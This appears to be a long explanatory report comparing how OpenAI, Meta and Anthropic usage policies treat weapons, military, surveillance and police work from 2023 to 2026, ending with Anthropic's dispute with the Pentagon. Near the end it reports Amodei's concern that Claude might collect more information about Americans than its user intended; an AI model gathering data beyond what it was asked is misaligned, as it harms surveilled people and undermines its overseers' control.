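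OpenAI has also loosened its rules on government decisions since 2023. The old policy banned high-risk government decision-making, including in law enforcement. The October 2025 text bans only the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", and lists law enforcement and national security among those areas. A police department may therefore use a model to help decide whom to investigate if a person reviews the decision and the use breaks no other rule, such as the ban on predicting crime solely from someone's personal traits.

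The approval clause let OpenAI approve an army's use of its models for national security, but the clause did not lift the ban on weapons, which did not mention approval. Under the public text, an approved army could use ChatGPT to plan fuel deliveries but not to aim a gun.

When OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the US military would get access to ChatGPT, the Pentagon was asking for broader terms that would allow "all lawful uses", according to Albergotti (2026) in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. Armies can lawfully develop, buy and use many weapons, so those terms would have conflicted with OpenAI's public policy, which did not mention exceptions.

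### November 2026: exceptions for partners

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the current text, repeats the October 2025 ban on weapons word for word. OpenAI kept the existing approval clause but added "law enforcement" to it. Since November 20, a detective has needed OpenAI's approval to have a model summarise witness interviews, even if a person checks every summary. OpenAI also widened the rule on automation from "high-stakes decisions" to "high-stakes actions", including transactions and submissions. This change matters because models increasingly carry out tasks as well as give advice.

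These changes tightened the policy, but a paragraph headed "OpenAI-approved use" loosens it. Under this paragraph, which has no equivalent in the October 2025 text, OpenAI "may grant specific partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions." OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, and "may" require written terms.

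A military customer can therefore need two separate permissions. Under the approval clause, it needs OpenAI's approval to use the models for national security. If its project involves weapons, it also needs an exception from the weapons ban. OpenAI may well grant both together.

A company that makes missiles to shoot down drones might want a model to write part of the guidance software. Before 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited this as both weapons development and military work. The January 2024 text still prohibited it as weapons development. So did the October 2025 text, even if OpenAI had approved the company's national security work. The current policy prohibits it unless OpenAI approves it.

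The new paragraph refers to "certain restrictions" without listing them, and does not say outright that OpenAI can waive the ban on weapons. Its one example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement, which OpenAI supports "subject to the requirements described above". That phrase more naturally refers to the approval and conditions just described. It could arguably include the weapons ban, so that partners must still obey it, but an exception that left every ban in place would exempt them from very little. It would also be odd for the weapons ban to bind every partner when the national security principles that OpenAI adopted in July 2026, and has now incorporated into the policy, leave room for some uses in targeting.

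Under the paragraph, partners, like all other customers, must still preserve human judgment and accountability over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and follow the principles' prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and on evading the law or oversight. But these limits leave out much of what the weapons ban prohibits. The ban applies to developing, buying or using a weapon at all, while the rule about human judgment affects how an army uses one, so the missile maker could follow that rule and still do what the ban forbids.

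OpenAI described this revision better than the one in January 2024. In a changelog entry dated October 21, it gave users 30 days' notice and said that the update incorporates the national security principles and sets out approval requirements for national security and law enforcement. This wording could suggest that both requirements were new, but only the law enforcement requirement was. The entry also omits the power to grant exceptions, arguably the most important change for military customers.

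A separate summary, OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), also leaves out that power, but it adds that existing agreements continue to apply, "including any express permissions". This suggests that some customers may already have had permission to do things the general policy forbade.

### What the public text no longer shows

Readers of the current policy cannot tell whether the weapons ban binds a particular arms manufacturer or defence ministry, because the policy does not name the exempted partners, give the number of exceptions or list the rules that OpenAI is willing to waive. It is unclear whether OpenAI can waive even the privacy rules, under which customers may "never" use the services to build facial recognition databases without consent.

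Klyman pointed out in 2024 that a developer whose policy bans weapons work might still negotiate a custom contract with a weapons manufacturer, and that developers rarely explain how they enforce their rules. OpenAI now admits that it makes exceptions, which is more candid than granting them privately under an unqualified ban.

A usage policy also reveals little about what customers ask for. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had wanted a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained the documents behind the report by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. No version of the policy would have disclosed the request, because it concerned the model's behaviour rather than the terms of use.

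The new paragraph nonetheless makes it harder to hold OpenAI to its rules. If a journalist had discovered in early 2026 that OpenAI was helping a partner build a missile, that work would have contradicted the published policy, and OpenAI would have had to explain why. Today, OpenAI might have granted an exception for the same work. To argue that the company had broken its rules, the journalist would need to see the exception's terms, which the policy does not require OpenAI to publish.

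## Defensive use at OpenAI and Meta

After OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, it needed another way to explain which military work it would accept. It often described the work as "defensive" or as help for "defenders", although neither word ever appeared in the weapons and military clauses of its usage policy. In July 2026 the company said that the difference between offence and defence was the wrong place to draw a line. Meta kept a complete ban on military use in the licence for its Llama models but let the US military use them.

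### What counts as defensive

A radar that spots drones can protect a base. The same radar, running the same software, can protect an attack if an army sends it forward with a column of tanks. A supplier that promises to build only defensive systems therefore promises little about how the army will use them.

Tools that find flaws in software are even harder to classify. A power company can run one on the software that controls its grid and fix the flaws it finds. A foreign intelligence service with a copy of the same software would get the same list of flaws and could save it for an attack.

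Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, advises the public to be wary when companies say that nobody uses their technology for "offensive" purposes. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she points out that Google called its object-detection software for Project Maven "non-offensive" in 2018. Companies may make such claims to calm critics, or because they misunderstand how people and machines share the work of fighting. Shoker writes that the trigger is the "least AIish component" of an AI weapons system.

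OpenAI did not define "defensive," though a fairly tight definition is possible. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 comes close to one in its exemption for weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle. The exemption depends on what the weapon protects and how urgent the threat is, a test that an outsider could apply to most cases.

### Cyber defenders, then drones

On October 24, 2024, the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) explained its approach to the subject. Its leading example was its existing work with DARPA to "help cyber defenders better protect critical networks". It also said it might help with logistics, translation, scientific research, and studies of how to reduce civilian harm. The company did not promise to do only defensive work, but it cited limits from its usage policy, which it summarised as a ban on using its technology "to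 harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons".

Six weeks later OpenAI and Anduril, a company that makes drones and other military equipment, announced a partnership on systems that protect troops from drones. According to the companies' press release, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), they would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats. The models might then combine urgent data quickly and reduce the load on human operators. The systems were to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats". Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) described anti-drone systems as the partnership's initial focus.

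One way to respond to a drone is to shoot it down, which destroys property with a weapon. OpenAI's October summary, read literally, would seem to rule out helping with that. OpenAI could argue that its models would only sort information for the operators and that somebody else makes the gun, but the same argument would cover a model that sorts information for a bombing raid. If OpenAI would accept the first job and refuse the second, the reason must be that the first is defensive. The word "defensive" therefore worked as an unwritten exception to the policy's ban on weapons.

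Some OpenAI employees objected on internal forums on the day of the announcement, in messages that the Washington Post reviewed and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarises. They doubted that OpenAI could limit the technology to drone defence, and asked how it would prevent its use against aircraft with people in them. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer. Other employees supported the deal.

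Counter-drone work is easy to defend largely because shooting down a drone kills nobody on board. But the press release also listed "legacy manned platforms", meaning older kinds of aircraft with crews, among the threats facing American forces. It said the partnership would focus on drones, but it did not rule out work against crewed aircraft.

Executives answered that the project involved only defensive systems. They also argued that democratically elected governments needed the technology, because authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees replied that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

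Anduril's other business made the executives' assurance harder to check. The company already had a contract to supply hardware and software for the first phase of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of small drones, according to Military Times' *Anduril, OpenAI join to boost counter-drone tech for US bases, troops* (2024). The Decoder reports that Anduril was also developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks. The press release promised "robust oversight" but did not explain what would keep a model trained for one Anduril product out of another.

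### One contract, two descriptions

On June 16, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It said the work would help the Pentagon "transform its administrative operations", and gave three examples: health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchasing, and "proactive cyber defense". The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), published the same day, was much blunter, stating that OpenAI would build prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" here means roughly the office work of any large organisation.

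The two descriptions are compatible. "Warfighting" can include planning and intelligence as well as combat, and a contract for prototypes may begin with routine ones. An official in the Pentagon's AI office told Breaking Defense that the project would include AI agents, programs that complete routine tasks with little supervision (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025). But OpenAI's announcement mostly described administrative work, and the one military task it named was a form of defence. It did not say that the contract covered warfighting.

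The phrase "proactive cyber defense" could mean searching the Pentagon's own networks for intruders before they do damage. It could also mean breaking into an adversary's computers to stop an attack at its source, which the adversary would certainly consider an attack itself. OpenAI did not say which it meant.

OpenAI's usage policy was still the firmer limit. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that every use had to comply with the policy, and that it prohibited developing or using weapons. The Pentagon has since extended the contract by a year, to June 2027, according to the contract-tracking site HigherGov.

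In February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) again mentioned the company's help for cyber defenders. It announced that ChatGPT was coming to a Pentagon platform with 3 million users, very few of whom can be cyber defenders.

The same month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with two companies in a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Unnamed people familiar with the project said that OpenAI's technology would only turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Unlike the reassurance executives gave about Anduril, this one was about how small a part OpenAI's technology would play, not whether the swarm would defend or attack. Shoker notes that the usage policy permits different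 answers depending on whether one judges the model alone or the whole weapon system it belongs to.

### The July 2026 principles

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI no longer distinguished between attack and defence when it described its limits. In a letter to Amnesty International dated May 12, OpenAI (2026) listed three red lines for its work with the Pentagon, covering mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and also ruled out illegal activity.

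OpenAI wrote that the national security principles it published on July 8 do not categorically exclude "offensive and defensive military operations". It also wrote that "a categorical distinction between offense and defense" is not the right line, because the same operation can count as either, strategically or tactically, depending on its purpose, context and intended effects.

A country fighting off an invasion may bomb the invader's airfields, which is an attack made in self-defence. The invader may put counter-drone guns around a fuel depot on land it has seized, using defensive weapons to keep what it took. A company that promised to support only defence would have to say whether it meant the weapon, the operation or the war, because one can be defensive while another is offensive.

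That is a good reason not to rely on the word "defensive" alone, but a weaker reason to have no line between defensive and offensive use. OpenAI could have limited its help with weapons to systems that intercept incoming drones and missiles, which would have covered the Anduril project as its executives described it. This limit would have left some hard cases, but so do the limits OpenAI kept. Whether a commander has exercised "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force depends on context at least as much as whether a raid is defensive does.

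Apart from the ban on mass domestic surveillance, the remaining limits mostly concern how a government decides to use force and whether it obeys the law, rather than whether the force is defensive. A first strike on another country's radar stations could satisfy them if it were lawfully authorised and carefully planned by accountable officers. If OpenAI still told its staff that it worked only on defensive systems, it would have trouble explaining its part in such a strike. In December 2024 employees could ask how the company would limit its technology to defence, because executives had said that it would. OpenAI no longer makes that general promise, and can say so to anyone who asks about a new project.

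Still, the old "defensive" label had barely constrained OpenAI, because it was undefined and executives could apply it to any project they liked. Under the new principles, reviewers of a system intended for targeting should consider its role in choosing targets, how close it comes to the use of force, and whether people can manage it effectively. Reviewers would learn more about the drone swarm from those questions than from debating whether it is defensive. A company that may support attacks is also more honest if it says so, but less would have been lost if OpenAI had replaced the label with a narrower rule.

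OpenAI still calls its work defensive when it promotes it. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the post that introduced OpenAI's principles, says the company is expanding its work in "critical defensive areas, particularly cyber and biosecurity". The post does not mention offensive operations, which appear only in the linked document. The word "defensive" fits some of OpenAI's programmes well. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a $1 billion commitment to help protect services such as water, electricity and banking, whose providers do not carry out offensive operations.

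### Meta's ban and the exception beside it

Meta lets anyone download its Llama models and run them on their own computers, under a licence that prohibits certain uses. The *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for example, incorporates Meta's acceptable use policy by reference, so a user who breaks the policy also breaks the licence.

Meta's 2023 *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything subject to American arms export rules. The military clause was about as broad as OpenAI's old ban. It made no exception for defence, so it covered missile defence systems as well as missiles. By September 2024, Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 also prohibited uses related to materials and activities subject to US laws on biological and chemical weapons.

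Two months later Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies, and the companies that work for them, could use Llama. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the partners. In one fairly harmless example from the post, Oracle was using Llama to help technicians find faults in aircraft. But Scale AI, which prepares data and models for customers, was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

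The second example would be hard to describe as purely defensive, and Clegg did not describe it that way. In the post, he used "defense" in the usual American sense, to mean the military. He wrote that countries should use AI ethically and in line with international law, but he set no limit on its use in attacks and did not mention that Meta's own policy prohibited military use. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV described the permission as an exception to the policy, while Assaad (2024) wrote in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* that the permission appeared to contravene the policy.

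Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, repeats the ban on military uses, warfare and espionage, including the reference to biological and chemical weapons laws, and makes no exception for the United States or anyone else. A reader comparing the licence text from before and after November 2024 would therefore find no change, although Lockheed Martin could now do what the text forbids.

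A hint of the exception appears in Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, where the company invites government agencies and their partners to write in if the policy prohibits what they want to do, and says it will consider requests "on a case-by-case basis". The FAQ includes a worked example explaining that a power company may not use Llama to manage a city's electricity grid, but no example of a prohibited military use.

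The ban was also difficult to enforce. According to GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, Chinese university researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, used Llama 2 to build a chatbot for military questions, whose intended uses included intelligence analysis and command decisions. Reuters first reported this on November 1, 2024, the same month as Clegg's announcement. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded. The clause could therefore restrain only users who worry about breaking a licence, such as large American contractors, and Meta had exempted those contractors.

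In August 2026, Meta's developer site still had the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans military use. Meta's newer models may make the ban less important. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer on August 10 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. *Meta AI*, a page by the model-hosting company Baseten, refers to a usage policy for Muse Glimmer as well, so Meta may not have given up its restrictions entirely. But an army that downloads the model could argue that it accepted only the Apache licence.

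*Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta has also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the numbers a user needs to run the model independently. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants American open models to be "the best globally", according to his essay quoted in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Clegg had used much the same argument to justify opening Llama to the military. If Meta releases its later models under Apache 2.0 too, its written ban on military use will remain mainly in the licences of models that fewer and fewer people have a reason to download.

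## Anthropic's usage policy, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's usage policy bans particular activities, such as designing weapons or tracking people without their consent, whereas Meta's Llama licences ban military use in general. Since at least June 2024, the policy has also let Anthropic agree on different restrictions with some governments.

In *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, Rijo (2026) counts five editions of the policy, two of them from June 2024. The table compares the first June 2024 edition with the 2025 and 2026 editions.

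| Subject | From June 6, 2024 | From September 15, 2025 | From November 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans making, designing, marketing or distributing them | Also names high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Also names software, components and the arming of drones, but bans sales only if they are illegal |
| Tracking people without consent | Covers "physical location, emotional state, or communication" | Same words | Adds movements, online activities, associations and the analysis of old data |
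| Police | Bans all official use except a short list | Bans "prohibited" purposes | Bans making or suggesting decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or charge, among other uses |
| Political campaigns | Bans promoting any candidate, party or position | Bans personalised targeting of voters | Bans deception, but not personalised targeting as such |
| Government exception | Lets Anthropic "tailor use restrictions" by contract | Same words | Same words |

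### Weapons, and the software that aims them

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade customers to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute weapons", explosives or other systems designed to harm people, but the clause did not mention using them. An artillery officer who asked Claude to calculate the firing angle for a howitzer would not have been making or selling anything. Anthropic could not easily have objected under this clause, though it could have under a separate rule against facilitating violence. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, a post from the same month, described the limit more broadly, referring to the policy's restrictions on "the design or use of weapons".

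The September 2025 clause, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) reproduces, added high-yield explosives and the four kinds of weapon in the table. This mostly spelled out what Anthropic already prohibited, since the old clause covered all weapons and explosives.

Anthropic did not highlight its stricter weapons clause when it announced the new policy in August 2025. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that the announcement was about AI agents and political content. The Verge, a technology news site, found the new weapons wording by comparing the two versions. Anthropic had little to gain from hiding a stricter rule, and may have thought this one too obvious to mention. Still, anyone who relied on the announcement would have missed the change, and could have missed a weaker clause just as easily.

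The 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, changed more. It bars customers from developing or operating software or components for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", so the howitzer calculation now clearly breaks the rule. Customers also may not put weapons on drones, vehicles or other unmanned platforms, so they can't use Claude to fit a grenade release to a consumer drone.

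Anthropic made these additions in response to attempted misuse. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Verge's report on the new policy, says that Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude to develop guidance or control software for weapons. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes conventional weapons among its seven areas of misuse.

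The clause covers defence as well as attack. Software that aims a gun at an incoming drone breaks it as clearly as software that aims at a person, so an ordinary customer could not use Claude for the kind of work OpenAI took on with Anduril.

The clause refers twice to "weapons functionalities of weapons systems", which may narrow the ban by suggesting that a weapons system has other parts the ban does not reach. A manufacturer could argue that a tank's gearbox is one of them. Anthropic could answer that the whole tank is a weapon, and that the clause also bans designing weapons. The new policy also states that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", so the manufacturer can use Claude for its payroll.

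The weapons clause is looser on sales and marketing than it was in 2024, though the rest of it is stricter. The old text banned marketing and distributing weapons, whether or not the sale was legal. The current one bans acquiring, selling or transferring them "illegally", or getting around controls such as export licences. A gun shop can therefore ask Claude to write its advertisements, and a missile maker can ask for a sales brochure for a defence ministry.

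### "Battlefield management" and tracking

Anthropic's 2024 usage policy banned tracking people without their consent and listed three examples: facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications", a phrase Anthropic had used in an earlier edition. Battlefield management software shows commanders where their own forces and the enemy's are.

The current policy still lists "battlefield management" among the forbidden forms of tracking, but without the word "applications". Anthropic probably kept the phrase in 2025 too, since Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes the main part of that year's clause, which matches the 2024 wording exactly.

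However, the phrase is only an example of tracking people, so it prohibits less than it might seem to. It most naturally covers software that follows enemy soldiers, who have not agreed to be tracked, and probably does not cover software that counts an army's own ammunition. A staff officer who used Claude to schedule fuel deliveries for a tank brigade would probably break none of Anthropic's rules, although OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare" would have prohibited the same use of its models.

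The rest of the tracking clause changed a good deal in November 2026 and now applies to "analysis of previously collected data" as well as to monitoring in real time. Under the 2024 wording, an agency that had Claude search purchased phone location records for people who attended a protest could say that it was only reading old records, not tracking anyone. It can't make that argument under the new wording. Having bought the records legally doesn't help the agency either, because the clause depends on whether the people consented.

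The policy allows "aggregated or anonymized analysis" only if nobody uses it for the prohibited purposes. The agency could therefore count the protesters but not identify them, even though the records came without names.

Anthropic has also banned building or improving tools for prohibited surveillance. Under the old clause, a company still writing its surveillance software could argue that it had not yet tracked anybody. Anthropic seems to have acted against such companies anyway. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial platform, not yet in operation, for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf.

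Two other rules in the same section have gained qualifiers since 2024. Anthropic used to ban any use of Claude to score people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour. It now bans this only when done "without notification or their consent". The grammar is unclear, but if notification alone is enough, a city could announce that it will rate its residents' behaviour and then do so without their consent. The ban on systems that infer people's emotions now has an exception for "medical or safety reasons", which an employer might well cite to monitor lorry drivers' faces for anger.

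### The list of permitted police uses

The 2024 policy banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", with two exceptions. Police could use Claude for back-office work, such as training, accounting and summarising documents. They could also use it to analyse data to find missing people, and for related purposes, as long as this did not impair anyone's liberty or rights.

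In 2025 Anthropic replaced this arrangement and said that the new wording did not change what was allowed. The change to the section's heading alone makes that claim hard to accept. The 2024 heading ruled out "Law Enforcement" purposes in general, while the 2025 heading, as Gizmodo quotes it, rules out only "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes". Police could previously use Anthropic's products only for the listed exceptions, but under the 2025 version they can use them for anything Anthropic has not prohibited.

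The 2024 policy prohibited a traffic officer from using Claude to estimate a car's speed from the length of its skid marks, because this is neither back-office work nor a search for a missing person. Once the general ban was removed, it would be hard to find a rule against this use, which involves no tracking and no decision about parole or sentencing. The new wording was simpler, but the claim that it allowed nothing new was inaccurate, at least as a description of the text.

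Anthropic may have meant that it would keep enforcing the policy as before. The old exceptions were loosely worded, and the company may already have let police do things not strictly on the list. Some evidence also suggests that it did not use the new wording to allow the uses critics fear most. Gizmodo, relaying a Semafor report, wrote that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the policy and that Anthropic's refusal to allow surveillance was annoying the Trump administration.

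The current text has a broader rule that forbids police uses that violate or impair anyone's "liberty, civil liberties, or human rights". In 2024, similar wording limited only the permission to search for missing people. The broader rule is difficult to apply because every lawful arrest impairs somebody's liberty. Anthropic presumably doesn't mean to ban everything that might help the police arrest someone, but a police department would find it hard to tell from the text which uses are still allowed.

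Anthropic's 2024 list also expressly permitted a detective to use Claude to work out from phone records where a trafficked child was last week. The current policy may forbid this. It no longer includes the permission, and its 2026 tracking clause forbids using old data to locate a person without their consent. The policy exempts journalism, content moderation and several other activities from the surveillance rules, but not the search for missing people. Anthropic would probably not close the detective's account, but the detective would have to rely on its discretion because the policy no longer expressly permits the search.

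The 2026 policy is also stricter about police decisions. It bans using Claude to "make or suggest" decisions to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence someone. A detective with twelve suspects may not ask Claude which one to interview first if the answer would suggest whom to investigate, even if the detective makes the final choice. OpenAI's current policy could allow this with OpenAI's approval and human review. Anthropic does let police use Claude for "legal research and analysis", such as asking what the law requires before they search a house.

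### What Anthropic called clarification in 2026

Anthropic announced the new policy in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), writing that most of the changes "are intended to clarify existing rules". Cornelißen reports in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) that Anthropic also said most of them reflected what it already enforced.

The account banned in June supports this, since Anthropic acted against someone for building surveillance tools months before it wrote a specific rule about them. Anthropic also says its new section on deceptive campaigns, which covers fake accounts and networks of fake news sites, gathers rules that had been scattered across the policy. But Cornelißen points out that a clarification can still matter to companies that build products on Claude, because a client or legal department can now hold them to rules that used to be only implied.

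Anthropic's rules on political campaigns changed in substance. The 2024 policy banned lobbying and promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position", so a volunteer could not use Claude to write a leaflet for a candidate. Anthropic revised these rules in 2025, and according to Rijo the new version banned "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Anthropic removed that ban in November 2026.

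A campaign can now have Claude write a different letter to each voter, based on the voter's age, job and past donations, as long as the letters are truthful and honest about who sent them. Part of the old limit may remain in the surveillance section. If the campaign chose its arguments by analysing what each voter had read online, a voter could fairly say it had monitored their "online activities" without consent. Anthropic does not say in the policy whether the surveillance rules cover this kind of campaigning.

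Anthropic's post covers these rules under the heading "Refocusing our elections section", where the company says it has refined its restrictions on political content in every version. Anthropic dropped a ban, which is more than a clarification, but it had claimed only that "most" of the changes were clarifications, so its summary was more careful than the one about police in 2025.

Some of the other changes also go beyond clarification:

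- Anthropic used to act against customers if it learned that they had broken the policy. It can now act if it suspects that they "may have", although it has added warnings to the possible penalties.
- When Claude controls a machine that could injure someone, such as an unarmed drone flying over a street, a qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it. This applies if nobody approves each of the machine's actions.
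- News and other media content that customers generate and publish automatically is no longer on the list of high-risk uses, which required a person to review it and the customer to disclose the use of AI.

According to Cornelißen, the headlines mostly concerned a different addition, a ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty towards Anthropic's models.

### The exception for governments

The weapons and surveillance clauses appear under "Universal Usage Standards", which Anthropic says apply to all users. But a paragraph near the top of the policy lets the company sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must first judge that the contract's restrictions and safeguards are enough to mitigate the potential harms. This paragraph is worded the same in 2024 and 2026.

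The paragraph exempts no ban from this power. Under the ban on targeting software, then, nobody may use Claude to aim a weapon unless Anthropic has agreed otherwise with a government. This is effectively a complete ban for private individuals, such as drone hobbyists. Armies are far more likely to have weapons to aim, and whether they may use Claude to do so depends on contracts that the public usually cannot read. Such contracts also determine how the ban on tracking people without consent applies to governments, which do much of the world's surveillance.

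ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, another entry on the same tracking site, notes that Anthropic has no public mechanism for disclosing the exceptions it grants. The exception is narrower than OpenAI's power to exempt "specific partners" in one respect, because only governments can get it. A missile maker acting for itself does not qualify, but it is less clear whether a contractor working for an army counts as a governmental customer.

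Anthropic publicly described its first exceptions in a June 2024 post on government access. Selected agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", for example to uncover sabotage campaigns or warn of military activity. An analyst at one of these agencies could presumably ask Claude to work out from intercepted messages which officers a foreign general was meeting, even though the general had not consented. Anthropic said that all its other restrictions still applied, including those on weapons, censorship and "malicious cyber operations". It also limited the exceptions to models at the second-lowest risk level of its safety framework.

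This was much more than OpenAI has disclosed about its exceptions. But the description was in a blog post, not in the policy, and covered only the exceptions that existed at the time. In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to let national security customers do more. According to an unnamed source, they would be able to conduct cyber operations with a person involved, get recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analysis, and produce material for war games and military training. Anthropic did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

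If Anthropic went ahead with this plan, it did not need to change the wording of its public policy. Going ahead would not necessarily have contradicted the 2024 post either, since an agency that breaks into a foreign network under lawful orders would not call its own operation "malicious".

Federal agencies may also be working under an older edition of the policy. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft, an update to the usage policy generally does not apply to an existing order unless the agency buys more services during that order or the law requires the change. If the agency considers an update material, the two sides negotiate. An agency that placed a one-year order in the summer of 2026 could therefore have kept the September 2025 weapons clause after November 12, without the new words about software and drones. It is reasonable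 to protect buyers from rule changes in the middle of a contract, but these terms delay stricter rules as well as looser ones.

The same terms make violations harder for Anthropic to detect. When an agency uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic's technology does not let the company see what the agency types or receives. Anthropic needs a reason to ask an agency how it uses Claude, but the agency must cooperate with reasonable requests.

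For government customers, the usage limits depend heavily on the contract terms Anthropic is willing to sign. Anthropic came under pressure over those terms in early 2026, when the Pentagon considered ending a $200 million contract because of the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, as TechRadar's *Pentagon may sever Anthropic relationship over AI safeguards* reported.

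## Anthropic and the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

The contract that the Pentagon threatened to end was a two-year agreement to bring AI into work across the military. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had awarded it to Anthropic in July 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that always ruled out two uses, and for a long time nobody objected. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), both limits were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

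The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that later added ChatGPT. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memorandum then made such wording standard for the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them.

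### Two limits

Amodei set out Anthropic's limits on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The company would not allow "mass domestic surveillance" or "fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He did not define mass domestic surveillance, but he wrote that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

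According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court's opinion describes the contract's limits slightly differently, as "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". The difference could matter in borderline cases. A programme that watched every foreign student in the United States would be domestic surveillance, but arguably not surveillance of Americans. A gun that finds and shoots down unmanned drones by itself is an autonomous weapon, though it may never kill anyone.

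In either wording, the limits prohibit much less than Anthropic's public usage policy, which forbids designing any weapon or tracking even one person without consent. The table compares the limits with the policy's current edition.

| Task for Claude | Does the public usage policy forbid it? | Do the two limits forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a missile that a soldier aims | Yes | No |
| Calculating the firing angle for a howitzer | Yes | No |
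| Following one American's phone without consent | Yes | No |
| Mapping the contacts of thousands of people abroad without their consent | Yes | No |
| Building profiles of millions of Americans from purchased records | Yes | Yes |
| Running a weapon that finds and attacks people with nobody involved | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for the military well before the deadline. According to the district court's order, the Pentagon's version of the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations by January 2026. Axios' October 2025 report of looser terms was therefore right, at least about cyber operations. In his statement, Amodei also listed operational planning among Claude's military uses and called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". Under the two limits, an air force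 could have Claude rank possible targets as long as a person decided which ones to strike.

### Purchased data and unreliable models

In his argument about surveillance, Amodei wrote that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record usually reveals little, such as that a phone was near a clinic on Tuesday morning. An analyst could combine it with other records to learn whose phone it was, where the owner worked and whom the owner met. No agency has enough analysts to do this for everyone, but Amodei wrote that AI can do it "automatically and at massive scale".

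A contract for "all lawful uses" allows this wherever the law does, even if the result is a file on every adult in the country. Anthropic therefore wanted a limit that did not depend on the law. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the person using it intended.

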